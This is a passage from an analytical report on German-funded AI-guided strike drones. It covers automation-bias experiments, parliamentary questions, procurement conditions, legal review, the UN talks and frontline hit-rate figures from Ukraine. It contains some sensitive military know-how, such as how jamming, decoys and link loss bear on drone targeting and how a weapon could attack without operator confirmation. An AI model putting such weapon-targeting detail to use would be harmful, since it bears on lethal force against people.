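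The clearest success comes from the French air force's research centre. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) had 40 military aircrew fly a low-altitude mission in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a drone proposed a target, with an image and a short statement of the target's position relative to a reference point. Half of these statements were wrong, and the crew member had ten seconds to judge whether each one was correct.

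At first the aircrew did hardly better than guessing, which would have got 50 per cent of the judgments wrong. Those who later received training got 48 per cent wrong and the others 51 per cent. The training took 45 minutes and consisted of 160 practice judgments on an ordinary computer, with feedback after each. A day later the trained group got 25 per cent wrong and the untrained group 43 per cent. The trained group also became faster, answering in 6.0 seconds instead of 7.5.

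Halving the error rate in only 45 minutes is a large improvement, but many errors remain. If the 25 per cent error rate applied equally to right and wrong proposals, an operator with 100 targets would permit two or three of the 10 wrong ones and reject 22 or 23 of the 90 correct ones. The researchers also tested the aircrew on exactly the judgment the aircrew had practised, and learning to read positions quickly off an image may not help people recognise a burnt-out tank.

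Explanations have a less certain effect. The largest military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), had 2,015 Israeli military personnel use a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no automation bias.

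Shereshevsky uses the result to criticise lawyers and ethicists who assume that people rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes. The criticism is fair, since many of them cite no experiments. But people can trust AI less than they trust humans and still trust it too much. Suppose only 60 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and participants approve 90 when the proposals come from officers and 80 when they come from AI. They trust the AI less than the officers, but they still approve at least 20 of its strikes that they should have rejected.

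It is unclear whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions, because the experiment measured approval rather than success at catching wrong targets. Explanations made people more willing to approve the AI's strikes, but the additional strikes could include unjustified ones, such as strikes on tractors. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations, which is encouraging. A manufacturer could use explanations to help operators judge targets or just to get more approvals, and approval rates alone would not show which.

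Changes to the display can help as well. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), a display used eye-tracking data to guide the attention of people commanding a simulated drone mission, and their performance improved. The sample was small and consisted mostly of students with military training. The guidance also took up only a small part of the field of view, so it would not work on someone looking elsewhere, which is a limitation for operators who have to watch several video windows.

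### From the laboratory to the drone

Most of the people in these experiments were not soldiers, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. There is some evidence that professionals take more care. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. It was more common among online workers who were paid to get through many small tasks and had little reason to check the AI's advice. Results from the general public may therefore exaggerate the problem. But the radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, even though they were experts doing their own job.

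None of these experiments could ethically recreate real danger, which could change the results in either direction. Fear of killing civilians might make an operator check a target more carefully, as the Israeli participants' caution about such strikes suggests. An operator under fire, whose comrades will die if the tank gets through, might approve a strike sooner.

Another difference is how often the proposals are wrong. Hurault's aircrew and Holbrook's participants received wrong advice about half the time. With a good weapon, an operator might see dozens of correct proposals in a row before a wrong one, and the radiologists' results suggest that this makes the wrong one harder to catch.

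An army can also override the judgment of an unbiased operator. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures may require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Even a well-trained and well-rested operator who follows such a procedure will approve wrong targets, and an experiment on individuals will not reveal this.

None of these experiments used Helsing's or Stark's software. The research on automation bias does not seem to include a public test of it, though one may exist. It is therefore unknown how many of the 10 wrong targets an operator using Altra or Minerva would catch. Helsing may have measured this with its training simulator, but it has not published any results.

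## What parliament, the ministry and Bundeswehr trials have checked

The German government can learn things about these drones that the public cannot, because it pays for them, can write requirements into the contracts, and can fire them on its own ranges before accepting delivery. Parliament, the Bundestag, can question the government and withhold the money. The ministry is the body outside the companies most likely to have checked whether a person controls each attack, and parliament is the most likely to have made the ministry explain itself.

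### Two questions about the first drones

By the end of 2024 Germany was paying for 4,000 AI-guided drones for Ukraine, apparently Helsing's HF-1. The AfD, a far-right opposition party, sent the government 21 written questions about them. The defence ministry replied for the government in January with *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (Bundesregierung, 2025).

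The government did not answer when asked whether the drones can choose between several possible targets, and by what criteria. It also did not say whether an attack can be called off once it has begun, and if so, whether by a person or by the drone's own code. It grouped these questions with others about the drone's weight, its training data and the location of servers, and replied that such details would reveal Ukraine's military capabilities.

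This reason has merit, because Russia could use the information. If it knew that a jammed drone turns back, it would know that jamming works, and if it knew that the drone attacks anyway, it could put out decoys. Still, half a year later Helsing's sales chief told journalists that the company's newer drone aborts and flies back if it loses contact. The government could probably have told parliament something similar about the older one.

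The last question was whether the drones count as lethal autonomous weapons. The government answered that they are not fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons completely removed from human control and which it rejects.

The government had just refused to say whether the drone picks its targets, so this is not an assurance that a person does, though a reader could easily take it as one. It is also unclear how much the government knew. According to the same reply, no German authority had taken part in programming the AI, Germany had no experience with such drones, and the contract was between the company and Ukraine. Ukraine was responsible for using the drones lawfully. The government argued that Germany does not become a party to the war because it has no control over how Ukraine uses them. That may well be right in law, but it gives the government little reason to look closely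 at how targets are chosen.

### What "beyond human control" leaves open

The AfD asked again in 2026, this time about AI weapons in general. The Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), dated 1 April, distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions and an international ban on fully autonomous ones.

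Whether a weapon is under human control depends on how broadly the term is defined. For example, a soldier might draw a box of ten by ten kilometres on a map, set a limit of one hour and launch a drone that will attack the first object its software classifies as a tank. Nobody looks at the target, but the soldier chose the area, the time and the kind of target, and gave the order to launch. One could say in good faith that this drone is under human control. Only a weapon that nobody launches or limits would be beyond human control in this sense, and no army would want to buy it.

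The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper that parliament's experts wrote for one of its members, notes that no legally binding definition of a lethal autonomous weapon exists. Most scholars and states, however, use the term for a weapon that, once activated, finds, selects and attacks targets without a human steering or confirming each attack. The drone in the box meets that definition but probably not the government's, so Germany could buy it while calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Nothing suggests that it has bought one. The government has also called for rules on weapons with autonomous functions, which would cover such a drone, but it has not specified what those rules should require.

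Eckert thinks the German position has loosened. In 2020 the government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon "as such", along with its limits and conditions. The Bundeswehr's new AI concept separates human control from human interaction. The ministry gave the example of a ship whose defences, once a person has released them, fight incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. A spokeswoman left open which steps of an attack a human must always take.

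The change may be smaller than it looks, because "the use as such, with its limits and conditions" could already have described the soldier who draws a box on the map. In 2020 the government's vagueness on this point mattered little, because the Bundeswehr had no drones of this kind. Now it is buying thousands of them, and the wording is no more precise. The Bundeswehr (2026) says on its website that people should keep making the "important decisions", but it does not specify whether choosing a single target is one of them.

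### The law and the lost link

The government told parliament in November that armed uncrewed systems must meet the same legal requirements as other weapons (Bundestag, *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme*, 2026). Parliament's researchers reach a similar conclusion in a paper that the defence journalist Wiegold quotes at length in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* (2026). Under international law, an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm and follow reasonable precautions, whether a person or a machine decided on it. The law does not prescribe which decisions a human has to take. How much human intervention is necessary depends mainly on how well the particular weapon works.

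This makes human approval partly an engineering question. The law may require little of the operator if the software can tell a tank from a tractor almost perfectly, but if the software often fails, the operator must be able to correct its mistakes. To apply this standard, a ministry would need to know the error rates of both the software and the operator.

The researchers also discuss weapons that lose their data link. They report several demands that a weapon should meet if it is to go on without contact:

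- It should be limited to a concrete target that someone identified beforehand, rather than a general target profile.
- The area and the time in which it acts alone should be extremely narrow.
- It should switch itself off or return safely when it leaves the area or the time runs out.
- Its behaviour during faults and jamming should be predictable.

These demands come from the international debate and are not settled law, but they help in judging a case that the public accounts of the HX-2 leave open, in which the link fails before the operator has confirmed a target. A drone that may then attack only the tank that a reconnaissance crew filmed minutes earlier, at the same spot, might meet the demands, but one that may attack any tank it finds nearby would fail the first.

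Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich who worked as an expert in the UN talks, concludes from this passage that strike drones, used correctly, do not pose a control problem. He told this to Wiegold, who discloses that they host a podcast together. Sauer's conclusion seems right for the case Wiegold describes, in which the link breaks and the drone continues its final approach by itself, because a person has already chosen the target. It does not cover a drone that has yet to find a target. It also depends heavily on the phrase "used correctly", and outsiders don't know the Bundeswehr's rules for correct use.

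### What the contracts might contain

The ministry can demand more in a contract than the law requires. The AfD asked whether the Bundeswehr requires makers such as Helsing and Rheinmetall to disclose their source code, so that it can rule out hidden functions. The government replied that it relies on national security and technological sovereignty, and that its contracts include provisions for key technologies.

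This answer is unclear because "provision" could mean that the Bundeswehr's engineers read every line of code, that a copy is kept in a safe in case the company goes bankrupt, or merely that a foreign buyer may not take the company over.

As Helsing itself points out, a tester learns little from the code about how a trained network recognises a tank. But the rule that a drone must wait for the operator's confirmation is probably ordinary software. An engineer with the source code could check whether the attack function can start without a confirmation, whether a customer can change this in a settings file, and how long a confirmation remains valid. Access to the code would therefore help a lot in establishing whether a person approves each attack, though it would hardly help in assessing whether that person can judge well.

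When asked how it influences the AI's training, the government said that it does so through contracts and that it ensures compliance with laws, regulations and rules of engagement. Contracts could be valuable here, for example by requiring the maker to train the software on tractors, buses and burnt-out tanks and to hand over the results, but the government gave no example of such a clause. It also said that the training data stay on servers in Germany or elsewhere in the EU, which concerns espionage more than targeting.

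Some of the government's other replies are circular. The AfD suggested that drone swarms might make significant human control impossible and asked how defences would remain effective. The government replied that it saw no danger because the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law and its rules of engagement. It referred back to this reply when the AfD asked who is responsible if a software fault makes a weapon attack civilians, how parliament can decide on ethical rules for deployments, and what the government had learned from the long dispute over armed drones. On responsibility, it added only that lawyers would have to assess each case.

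For more detail, the government pointed to its AI concept, a document of 46 pages plus annexes that was to set the framework for lawful and responsible use. The ministry has since released a public version. The concept covers AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, so it can set principles for the HX-2 without showing that the drone meets them. The government also mentioned a risk management process that weighs the risks of using AI against the risks of not using it. This comparison is sensible, because an army without such drones might lose more soldiers and have to rely on less accurate weapons, but its result depends on figures that are not public.

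### The budget committee's conditions

Parliament had the most influence on 25 February 2026, when the Bundestag's budget committee, which has to approve large arms contracts, voted on the HX-2 and the Virtus. According to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, the committee released about €540 million, half for 4,300 HX-2s and half for 2,200 Virtus drones, out of a framework worth up to €4.4 billion.

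The committee attached conditions in a binding resolution, including a cap on purchases of €1 billion per manufacturer. Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) reports that orders above the cap need a new vote, whereas Großwald describes renewed approval at each call-off. Approval at each call-off would give the committee more chances to ask about human control, since orders may take years to reach the cap. DroneXL (2026) reports that the ministry must also report to parliament on future spending under the seven-year agreements.

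The most important condition is that the ministry may buy series drones only after the weapon has passed qualification, the Bundeswehr's formal tests to prove that a weapon meets the contract's requirements. Firm orders so far cover only the drones that the Bundeswehr uses up in these tests (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026). A maker whose drone fails could lose hundreds of millions of euros.

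These accounts describe spending limits, reporting duties and proof that the drones work, but none mentions a condition about human control. A resolution could still contain one that news reports left out, though reporters would probably have mentioned a rule that a person must approve each attack, because it would have been news in Germany.

The Bundeswehr could still enforce a rule against attacks without human confirmation through qualification, the checks a drone must pass before it is bought in quantity. If the contract includes such a rule, the Bundeswehr has to verify that the drone follows it. If the contract only specifies range and hit rate, a drone that attacks without confirmation after losing its link could pass. The contracts are secret, so the public knows that the drones must meet requirements but not whether any of them concerns the operator.

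*Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr* (Wiegold, 2026) notes that the ministry legally classifies the drones as munitions rather than aircraft, so they do not need an aviation licence. Licensing would mostly concern safe flight, so skipping it removes little scrutiny of targeting, but it means one fewer outside examiner looks at the software.

The drones are unfinished. Wiegold writes that further development is part of the agreement and that the ministry wants to buy, test and train at the same time. Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026) describes an innovation clause meant to keep the technology current for years. The war in Ukraine gives good reasons for this, as a drone that never changes would soon be useless against new jammers. But it also means that soldiers will be using different software two years after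 qualification. It is not publicly known which updates would require new tests.

### Rheinmetall and the missing debate

On 15 April 2026 the committee also approved Rheinmetall's FV-014, according to Janes. The ministry signed that contract later than the other two, so the Bundeswehr will also test the drone later. With three suppliers, the ministry can compare them and could consider each maker's interface when choosing who gets the next order.

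Tobias Pflüger, a critic of German rearmament, objected just before the February vote that there was hardly any political debate. In IMI (2026), a journal article from an anti-militarist research group, he recalls that ethical criteria for use were central when Germany debated armed drones in 2020 and 2021. He complains that the government was now buying attack drones without any such criteria, and that the public was discussing only whether they work. He expected everyone from the Greens to the AfD to agree to the purchase.

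Pflüger opposes these weapons altogether, so a better debate would hardly have satisfied him. But the reported conditions support him on this point, because they concern costs and performance. The best-known political objection, the Greens' concern about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, also supports him. Ownership is a fair question, but it has no bearing on what a soldier sees before confirming a target.

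By late 2026 the ministry had its AI concept, the AfD had asked several useful questions, and the Left had introduced a motion for a binding international ban and regulation, summarised in the Bundestag's *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). "Without any criteria" therefore overstates the situation at that point. But most of this came after the vote, which was when parliament could most easily have set conditions.

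### The trials, from autumn 2025 to Lithuania

The debate over whether the drones work began with tests in autumn 2025. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung reports cited by Pflüger, the Bundeswehr flew the drones without live warheads to check their accuracy, assess the software and instruct future operators. The tabloid Bild reported that a Stark drone missed its target several times and that a drone crashed in a wood. The Financial Times also reported problems in tests with British forces. The Süddeutsche remarked that Bild had portrayed Helsing very favourably, and that Bild's former editor-in-chief had just become Helsing's head of communications. This is a reason not to rank the two companies by Bild's report, though it doesn't make the report false.

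In December General Carsten Breuer, Germany's highest-ranking soldier, rejected the bad reviews. He said both drones had a probability of over 90 per cent of destroying targets, according to a second-hand report by Kohanets and Frolova, *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose a unit launches 30 drones, 5 crash or turn back, and 23 of the other 25 hit. The drones then hit in 92 per cent of attacks but only 77 per cent of launches, and a newspaper could accurately report seven failures. The number of flights matters too. If 19 of 20 drones hit, the success rate in the trial is 95 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. Without knowing what Breuer counted and over how many flights, readers can't learn much from the figure, even about accuracy.

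In December 2025, Stark and the warhead maker TDW fired a Virtus with a live warhead in Bavaria, the first successful test of its kind in Germany according to STARK (2025). The Bundeswehr tested a network of reconnaissance and strike drones in the Altmark that month and at Ohrdruf in April 2026. At Ohrdruf the network successfully attacked static and moving targets in realistic scenarios, according to Spartanat (2026), and the army worked on its tactical procedures. Those procedures would include who gives which order, so the Bundeswehr may have learned more about human control at Ohrdruf than in any of the other trials, but the published results don't cover human control.

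The tests that count towards qualification took place at Meppen, the Bundeswehr's test centre for weapons and ammunition in north-west Germany. The Virtus passed the live-warhead stage at the end of August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The procurement office mentions only the November week in its own statement, so Höller dates both tests to that week. In that statement, which Wiegold quotes, the office says the drones had to show that they reliably hit the targets set for them and that the warhead goes off properly and has the intended effect.

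On 22 November, soldiers launched the HX-2 in Lithuania during Freedom Shield, an exercise with about 3,800 troops from eight NATO countries. Both drones carried inert warheads and hit tank targets at the Rūdninkai range near the Belarusian border while the head of the German army watched. InternetUA's *Зі штучним інтелектом. Німецька армія випробовувала у Литві два нові види безпілотників-камікадзе* (2026), which draws on Army Recognition, notes that no public report confirms resistance to intense jamming.

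| When | Trial | What it covered | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Bundeswehr tests without live warheads | Accuracy, software, instruction of operators | Disputed |
| Autumn 2025 | Stark's drone with British forces | Not disclosed | Problems, according to the press |
| December 2025 | Stark and TDW in Bavaria | Live warhead | Success, according to Stark |
| December 2025 and April 2026 | Altmark and Ohrdruf | Reconnaissance and strike drones as a network | Static and moving targets attacked in April |
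| August and November 2026 | Meppen | Hits and warhead effect | Both drones passed, no figures |
| November 2026 | Lithuania | Tactical use with inert warheads | Tank targets hit |

### What a hit leaves out

The published results nearly all concern whether the drones launched, hit their targets and exploded. These results could be the same whether the operator was careful, careless or absent. Buyers do need to know that a drone works before they ask who controls it, and accuracy also matters for civilians, because a drone that misses a tank by fifty metres may hit a house.

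The phrase "targets set for them" means that somebody at Meppen had decided in advance what the drone should hit. The test could therefore show whether the drone reached its target, but not whether it would have picked the right object by itself. To test for misidentification, the range must also contain objects that the drone should leave alone. With only ten old tanks on the range, a drone that attacks every large metal object scores ten out of ten. Adding a few tractors would make the test much harder.

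An operator who correctly refuses a strike can lower the hit rate. If the operator sees that the tank is a burnt-out wreck and withholds confirmation, the drone hits nothing, and the trial counts this either as a failure or not at all. An army that judges its crews and suppliers by hits would unintentionally favour operators who confirm every target.

The public results also don't show whether an operator at Meppen or Rūdninkai called off a drone in its dive, or how late an operator could still have done so. The latest point for cancelling would be easy to test with an inert warhead and could be given in seconds or metres before impact.

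Link loss is the most delicate case. The exercise in Lithuania included electronic warfare, but it is not known whether anyone jammed the two drones. If they had been jammed and both had still hit their tanks, reporters and the army would have treated this as a success. But if the link had failed before anyone confirmed the target, a hit would have meant that a drone attacked without approval. A better result for human control would have been for the drone to circle, abandon the attack and return.

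The Bundeswehr may have tested all of this in secret. Qualification is still running, and Höller quotes the military's requirement to test the "interaction of the various system components", which could include the operator's station. The autumn tests also looked at the software and at future operators. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, for the same reason as in January 2025. But the procurement office has not yet announced that the drones passed a test of what happens when the operator says no, although it did announce that the warheads work and could presumably report this result in one sentence too.

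Trials on a range are in any case a mild version of the front, where the HX-2's early results were much more mixed.

### The legal review

The legal review of new weapons ought to deal with human control directly. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Germany, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

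Lawyers start from the weapon's design and intended use. They first ask whether a treaty bans it outright, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers, then whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. They can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with restrictions, such as allowing its use only in areas without civilians.

Most of this legal review is routine for a strike drone, because armies have long used small warheads against tanks. The software is harder to review. If an operator confirms every target, the lawyers can rely on a person to tell a tank from a school bus, provided that the person can see the difference. If the drone is allowed to attack without a link and without confirmation, the software has to tell them apart, and the lawyers need its error rates. They have to know which case applies before they can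 do the review. So if Germany has reviewed the HX-2 thoroughly, the defence ministry should have a file stating what the drone does when its link fails before confirmation, which the public accounts leave unclear.

The public has no access to such a file. The treaty leaves the procedure to each state and does not require publication, and no international body checks the reviews. Germany does not seem to have published a review of the HX-2, the Virtus or the FV-014, or any restrictions resulting from one. Neither of the government's two replies to the AfD mentions a review, although the AfD did not ask about one.

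The drones for Ukraine may never have undergone a German review. Article 36 applies to the state that develops or acquires a weapon, and the government insisted that Ukraine, not Germany, was the buyer. Ukraine is bound by the same article, but it would have had to review the drones during an invasion and may not have had time.

A legal review is also poorly suited to drones that keep changing. It makes sense for an artillery shell, which behaves roughly the same in its twentieth year as in its first. A software update sent over the internet could let a drone break off, wait and attack again, which would arguably require new legal scrutiny. Whether the ministry's lawyers hear about every such update depends on internal rules that outsiders cannot examine.

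### The talks in Geneva

International rules could eventually fill some of these gaps. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a group of government experts agreed on a final report in September 2026. Parliament's researchers describe the approach as two-tiered. States would ban weapons with an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly. They would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation. According to Eckert, Germany argued in the talks that a human does not need permanent direct control.

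Reports conflict on the outcome of the talks. Wiegold writes that they failed in November, linking to a Guardian article of 21 November. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed on the same day to start drafting rules. Perhaps the push for a binding treaty failed but governments agreed on something weaker, which some would call a failure and others a start. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a slower route to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

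Rules of this kind would change little for an HX-2 that waits for its operator. They would matter for the drone assigned to a box on the map, because its area and flight time would have to satisfy others besides the soldier who drew the box. But the brigade in Lithuania is due to receive its strike drones in 2027, at least a year before the experts have to finish.

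## How the German drones have been used in Ukraine

Ukrainian soldiers were attacking Russian forces with Helsing's drones by spring 2025, about ten months before the German parliament approved any for the Bundeswehr. Jamming, bad weather and enemy fire make the front a harder test than any range. Combat can also test the promise of human control, but only if the drone's AI works. If the AI is missing or broken, a pilot has to steer the drone to the target by hand, so a person is in control only because the software can't take over.

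### The HF-1

Helsing's Ukrainian partner on the HF-1, a plywood flying wing, is the manufacturer Terminal Autonomy. Germany pays for the deliveries and Ukraine's defence ministry oversees the contract, according to *Helsing scales up HX-2 strike drones production for Ukraine* (Mukherjee, 2025). The German government's aid update of 14 January 2025 included 600 HF-1s (Rozouvan, 2025, *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine*). By April, Ukrainian special forces were using the drone against Russian air defences more than 50 kilometres behind the front, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* (2025).

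Some soldiers thought the HF-1 was a bad deal. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* reports Ukrainian soldier Oleksandr Karpiuk's view that Helsing charged €16,700 for a drone whose equivalent costs no more than €2,200. Terminal Autonomy had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. If these figures were right, nearly nine tenths of the price went to Helsing, and critics said its software worked less well than that on much cheaper drones. Simon Brünjes, Helsing's sales chief, denied that the HF-1 cost so much. Maksym Sheremet, who founded a drone laboratory in Kyiv, told Bloomberg that the software had had problems but by then worked really well, at distances of up to 75 kilometres.

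In July 2025 Brünjes said Ukraine had used "several hundred" of the 1,950 HF-1s delivered by then, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025). In November roughly 40 per cent of the delivered drones, or about 800, were still in Ukraine's stores, according to an internal German presentation that Bloomberg later obtained. Soldiers may not have wanted them, or Ukraine may have had too few crews, since the military had asked for many more trained people as well as more drones.

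Later reports on the HF-1 are more favourable. In July 2026 DW quoted Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant near Pokrovsk and apparently the same man who had complained about the price. He said that the HF-1 had performed poorly at first, that Helsing had responded to criticism, and that the drone had since hit more than 50 per cent of its targets in that area. His praise is more credible than the manufacturer's because he seems to be a former critic, but he did not say how many flights the figure covered.

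### The first HX-2s at the front

In February 2025 Helsing (2025) announced that it was building 6,000 HX-2 drones for Ukraine. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that an undisclosed international donor was paying for them, and the German defence ministry said at the time that it had made no commitment. By July the first drones were in Ukraine for qualification tests.

On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported that these tests had gone badly, citing a German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025 and five people who knew how the drones had performed. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) retells the report at length. According to the presentation, only 25 per cent of the HX-2s launched in frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult. The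 sources also said that Russian jamming had cut the connection between Helsing's drones and their operators.

The presentation also covered the three AI functions that both the HF-1 and the HX-2 should have had: midcourse guidance, which navigates on the way to the target; visual target acquisition, which finds the target; and terminal guidance. Espreso writes that the drones "didn't have all features installed", while Kyiv Post writes that they "lacked all the AI components necessary". The drones may therefore have lacked one function or all three.

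If an HX-2 had terminal guidance but no target acquisition, a person would have to find and mark the target on the video before the software flew the last stretch. If it had neither, the pilot would have to steer until impact, and the drone would miss or crash if its link failed. In both cases the software could not have chosen a target, so a person's choice of target would not be evidence that Helsing keeps its promise.

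Helsing (2026) responded the same day that more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the HX-2, and that the unit which had tested it wanted more than 1,000 additional drones. It also said that Ukraine had approved the drone for frontline use and listed it in a central ordering system, and that Helsing was delivering several hundred a month. The company told Bloomberg that it was not familiar with the presentation, disputed the high rate of failed launches and called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights encouraging.

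Much of this is compatible with Bloomberg's report. The drones can often fail on the catapult and still hit their targets well once in the air. A unit can also request 1,000 drones without anyone ordering them. The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders* reports Ukrainian army orders for more than 1,000, but Helsing's own statement says only that they were "requested". According to the presentation, Germany planned no follow-up order until Ukraine showed new interest, and requests from individual units do not contradict that.

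Helsing also called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified". A ministry spokeswoman confirmed that the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the document, and added that trials let companies test their systems under various conditions. Her remarks are a reason for some caution about the 25 per cent figure, but she did not say it was wrong, and lower-level officials often know about technical problems such as a faulty catapult before the leadership does.

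### Five hits in 14 attacks

The German newspaper WELT then published figures from a Ukrainian document that the German ministry had received. According to Militarnyi's summary of the investigation, the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, or 36 per cent. Russian air defence was mostly not the cause of the misses. The document listed the problems as unstable video, limited target acquisition and a rigid touch control that forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

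WELT's figure of five hits in 14 attacks gives only a rough estimate of the drone's true hit rate, with a standard 95 per cent interval of about 16 to 61 per cent. A drone that hits 60 per cent of the time would score five hits or fewer in about 6 out of 100 series of 14 attacks, and one that hits only 20 per cent of the time would score five or more in about 13 out of 100. The figure is therefore compatible with both a poor weapon and a fairly good one. These calculations also assume that the attacks were independent and took place under similar conditions, which is unlikely if one crew flew several of them and learned as it went.

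Helsing's results from the test range did not carry over to the front. The company reports hit rates close to 100 per cent from military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. At anything near that rate, the HX-2's five hits in 14 attacks in Ukraine would have been almost impossible. But low hit rates at the front are not unusual. According to Espreso, most drones early in the war effectively hit as little as 10 per cent of the time. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* reports that officials and company representatives replied that the data came from an earlier configuration and that upgrades would improve the results.

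According to Defence24, the HX-2's camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators had to fly dangerously close to identify a target and lost more drones before they could strike. These operators apparently wanted to see what they were attacking, even at the risk of losing the drone. But a pilot who flies closer to check a target will lose more drones than one who approves a grey shape from a kilometre away, and so may have the worse record despite being more careful. A zoom lens would improve human control by letting operators identify targets from a safer distance.

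### Wider use in 2026

In early March 2026, Russian sources published pictures of debris they believed came from an HX-2. They complained that the drones were hitting repair teams and road crews behind the front, according to Litnarovych in *Russia Complains German AI-Powered HX-2 Drones Are Now Hunting Targets*. That same month, a DW reporter accompanied an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk. The drone's motor failed to start on the first attempt, and after a successful launch the crew had to abort because clouds made navigation difficult. On its next deployment, without the reporter, the crew hit a lorry, and a reconnaissance drone filmed the strike.

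UNITED24, a Ukrainian state media outlet, gives a more flattering account in a video about Ukraine's 59th Brigade, described in DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. The soldiers said that about 80 per cent of launched drones hit their targets, and blamed the misses on faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss. They had destroyed a Russian rocket launcher parked far behind its firing position, and reported ranges of up to 88 kilometres. Their main request was for a larger warhead.

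In July the New York Times visited Helsing's secret factory in southern Germany. According to a summary of the article by the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал, about a hundred people work there, many of whom used to work in the car industry, and an HX-2 costs around €17,500. Helsing told the newspaper that about 70 per cent of HX-2 missions in Ukraine succeed.

The published figures count different things, so they do not form a clean trend.

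| Drone | Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-1, around Pokrovsk | More than 50% | Targets hit | A Ukrainian sergeant, to DW |
| HX-2, tests in 2025 | 25% | Drones that launched | German ministry presentation, via Bloomberg |
| HX-2, earlier configuration | 5 of 14 | Attacks that hit | Ukrainian document, via WELT |
| HX-2, by July 2026 | About 70% | Successful missions | Helsing, via the New York Times |
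| HX-2, undated | About 80% | Launched drones that hit | Soldiers, via Ukrainian state media |

The HX-2 has probably improved, since engineers can fix a catapult and soldiers learn to fly a new drone. It is unclear by how much, because the two highest figures come from the manufacturer and from a state outlet with an interest in showing successes. In late April, DW asked Helsing for the current hit rate and got no answer. DW's article of 3 July quotes Helsing as saying that the drones had not flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment. The New York Times article with the 70 per cent figure appeared eight days later. Helsing may have given DW its statement months earlier, but if the number of flights was still small, 70 per cent would be another weak figure.

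By October, Ukrainian units near the Russian border increasingly wanted the HX-2 LT, apparently a version of the HX-2, according to a defence industry source quoted in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026). Many other drones rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which is not available everywhere near the border, but the HX-2 has its own radio link. The source said this allowed it to hit targets near the city of Donetsk that other drones could not reach, and that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025.

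That number is possible. If Helsing delivered only 300 drones a month from January to September, Ukraine received 2,700. But all of this comes from one unnamed person, who spoke of "our end-users", as a supplier would. Two days later, 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* ("Alternative to Starlink or marketing ploy", 2026) attributed the same claims about the HX-2 to sources in Ukraine's defence establishment. A reader of that article would think that the customer had vouched for the drone. The article is otherwise sceptical. It cites a warning from analysts at Defense Express, a Ukrainian trade publication, that independent sources can hardly verify the claims for now, and it casts doubt on whether European factories can build enough drones. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet strike drones in the summer of 2026 alone, far more than the number of HX-2s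 Helsing could have delivered in that time at several hundred a month.

### When the software could decide

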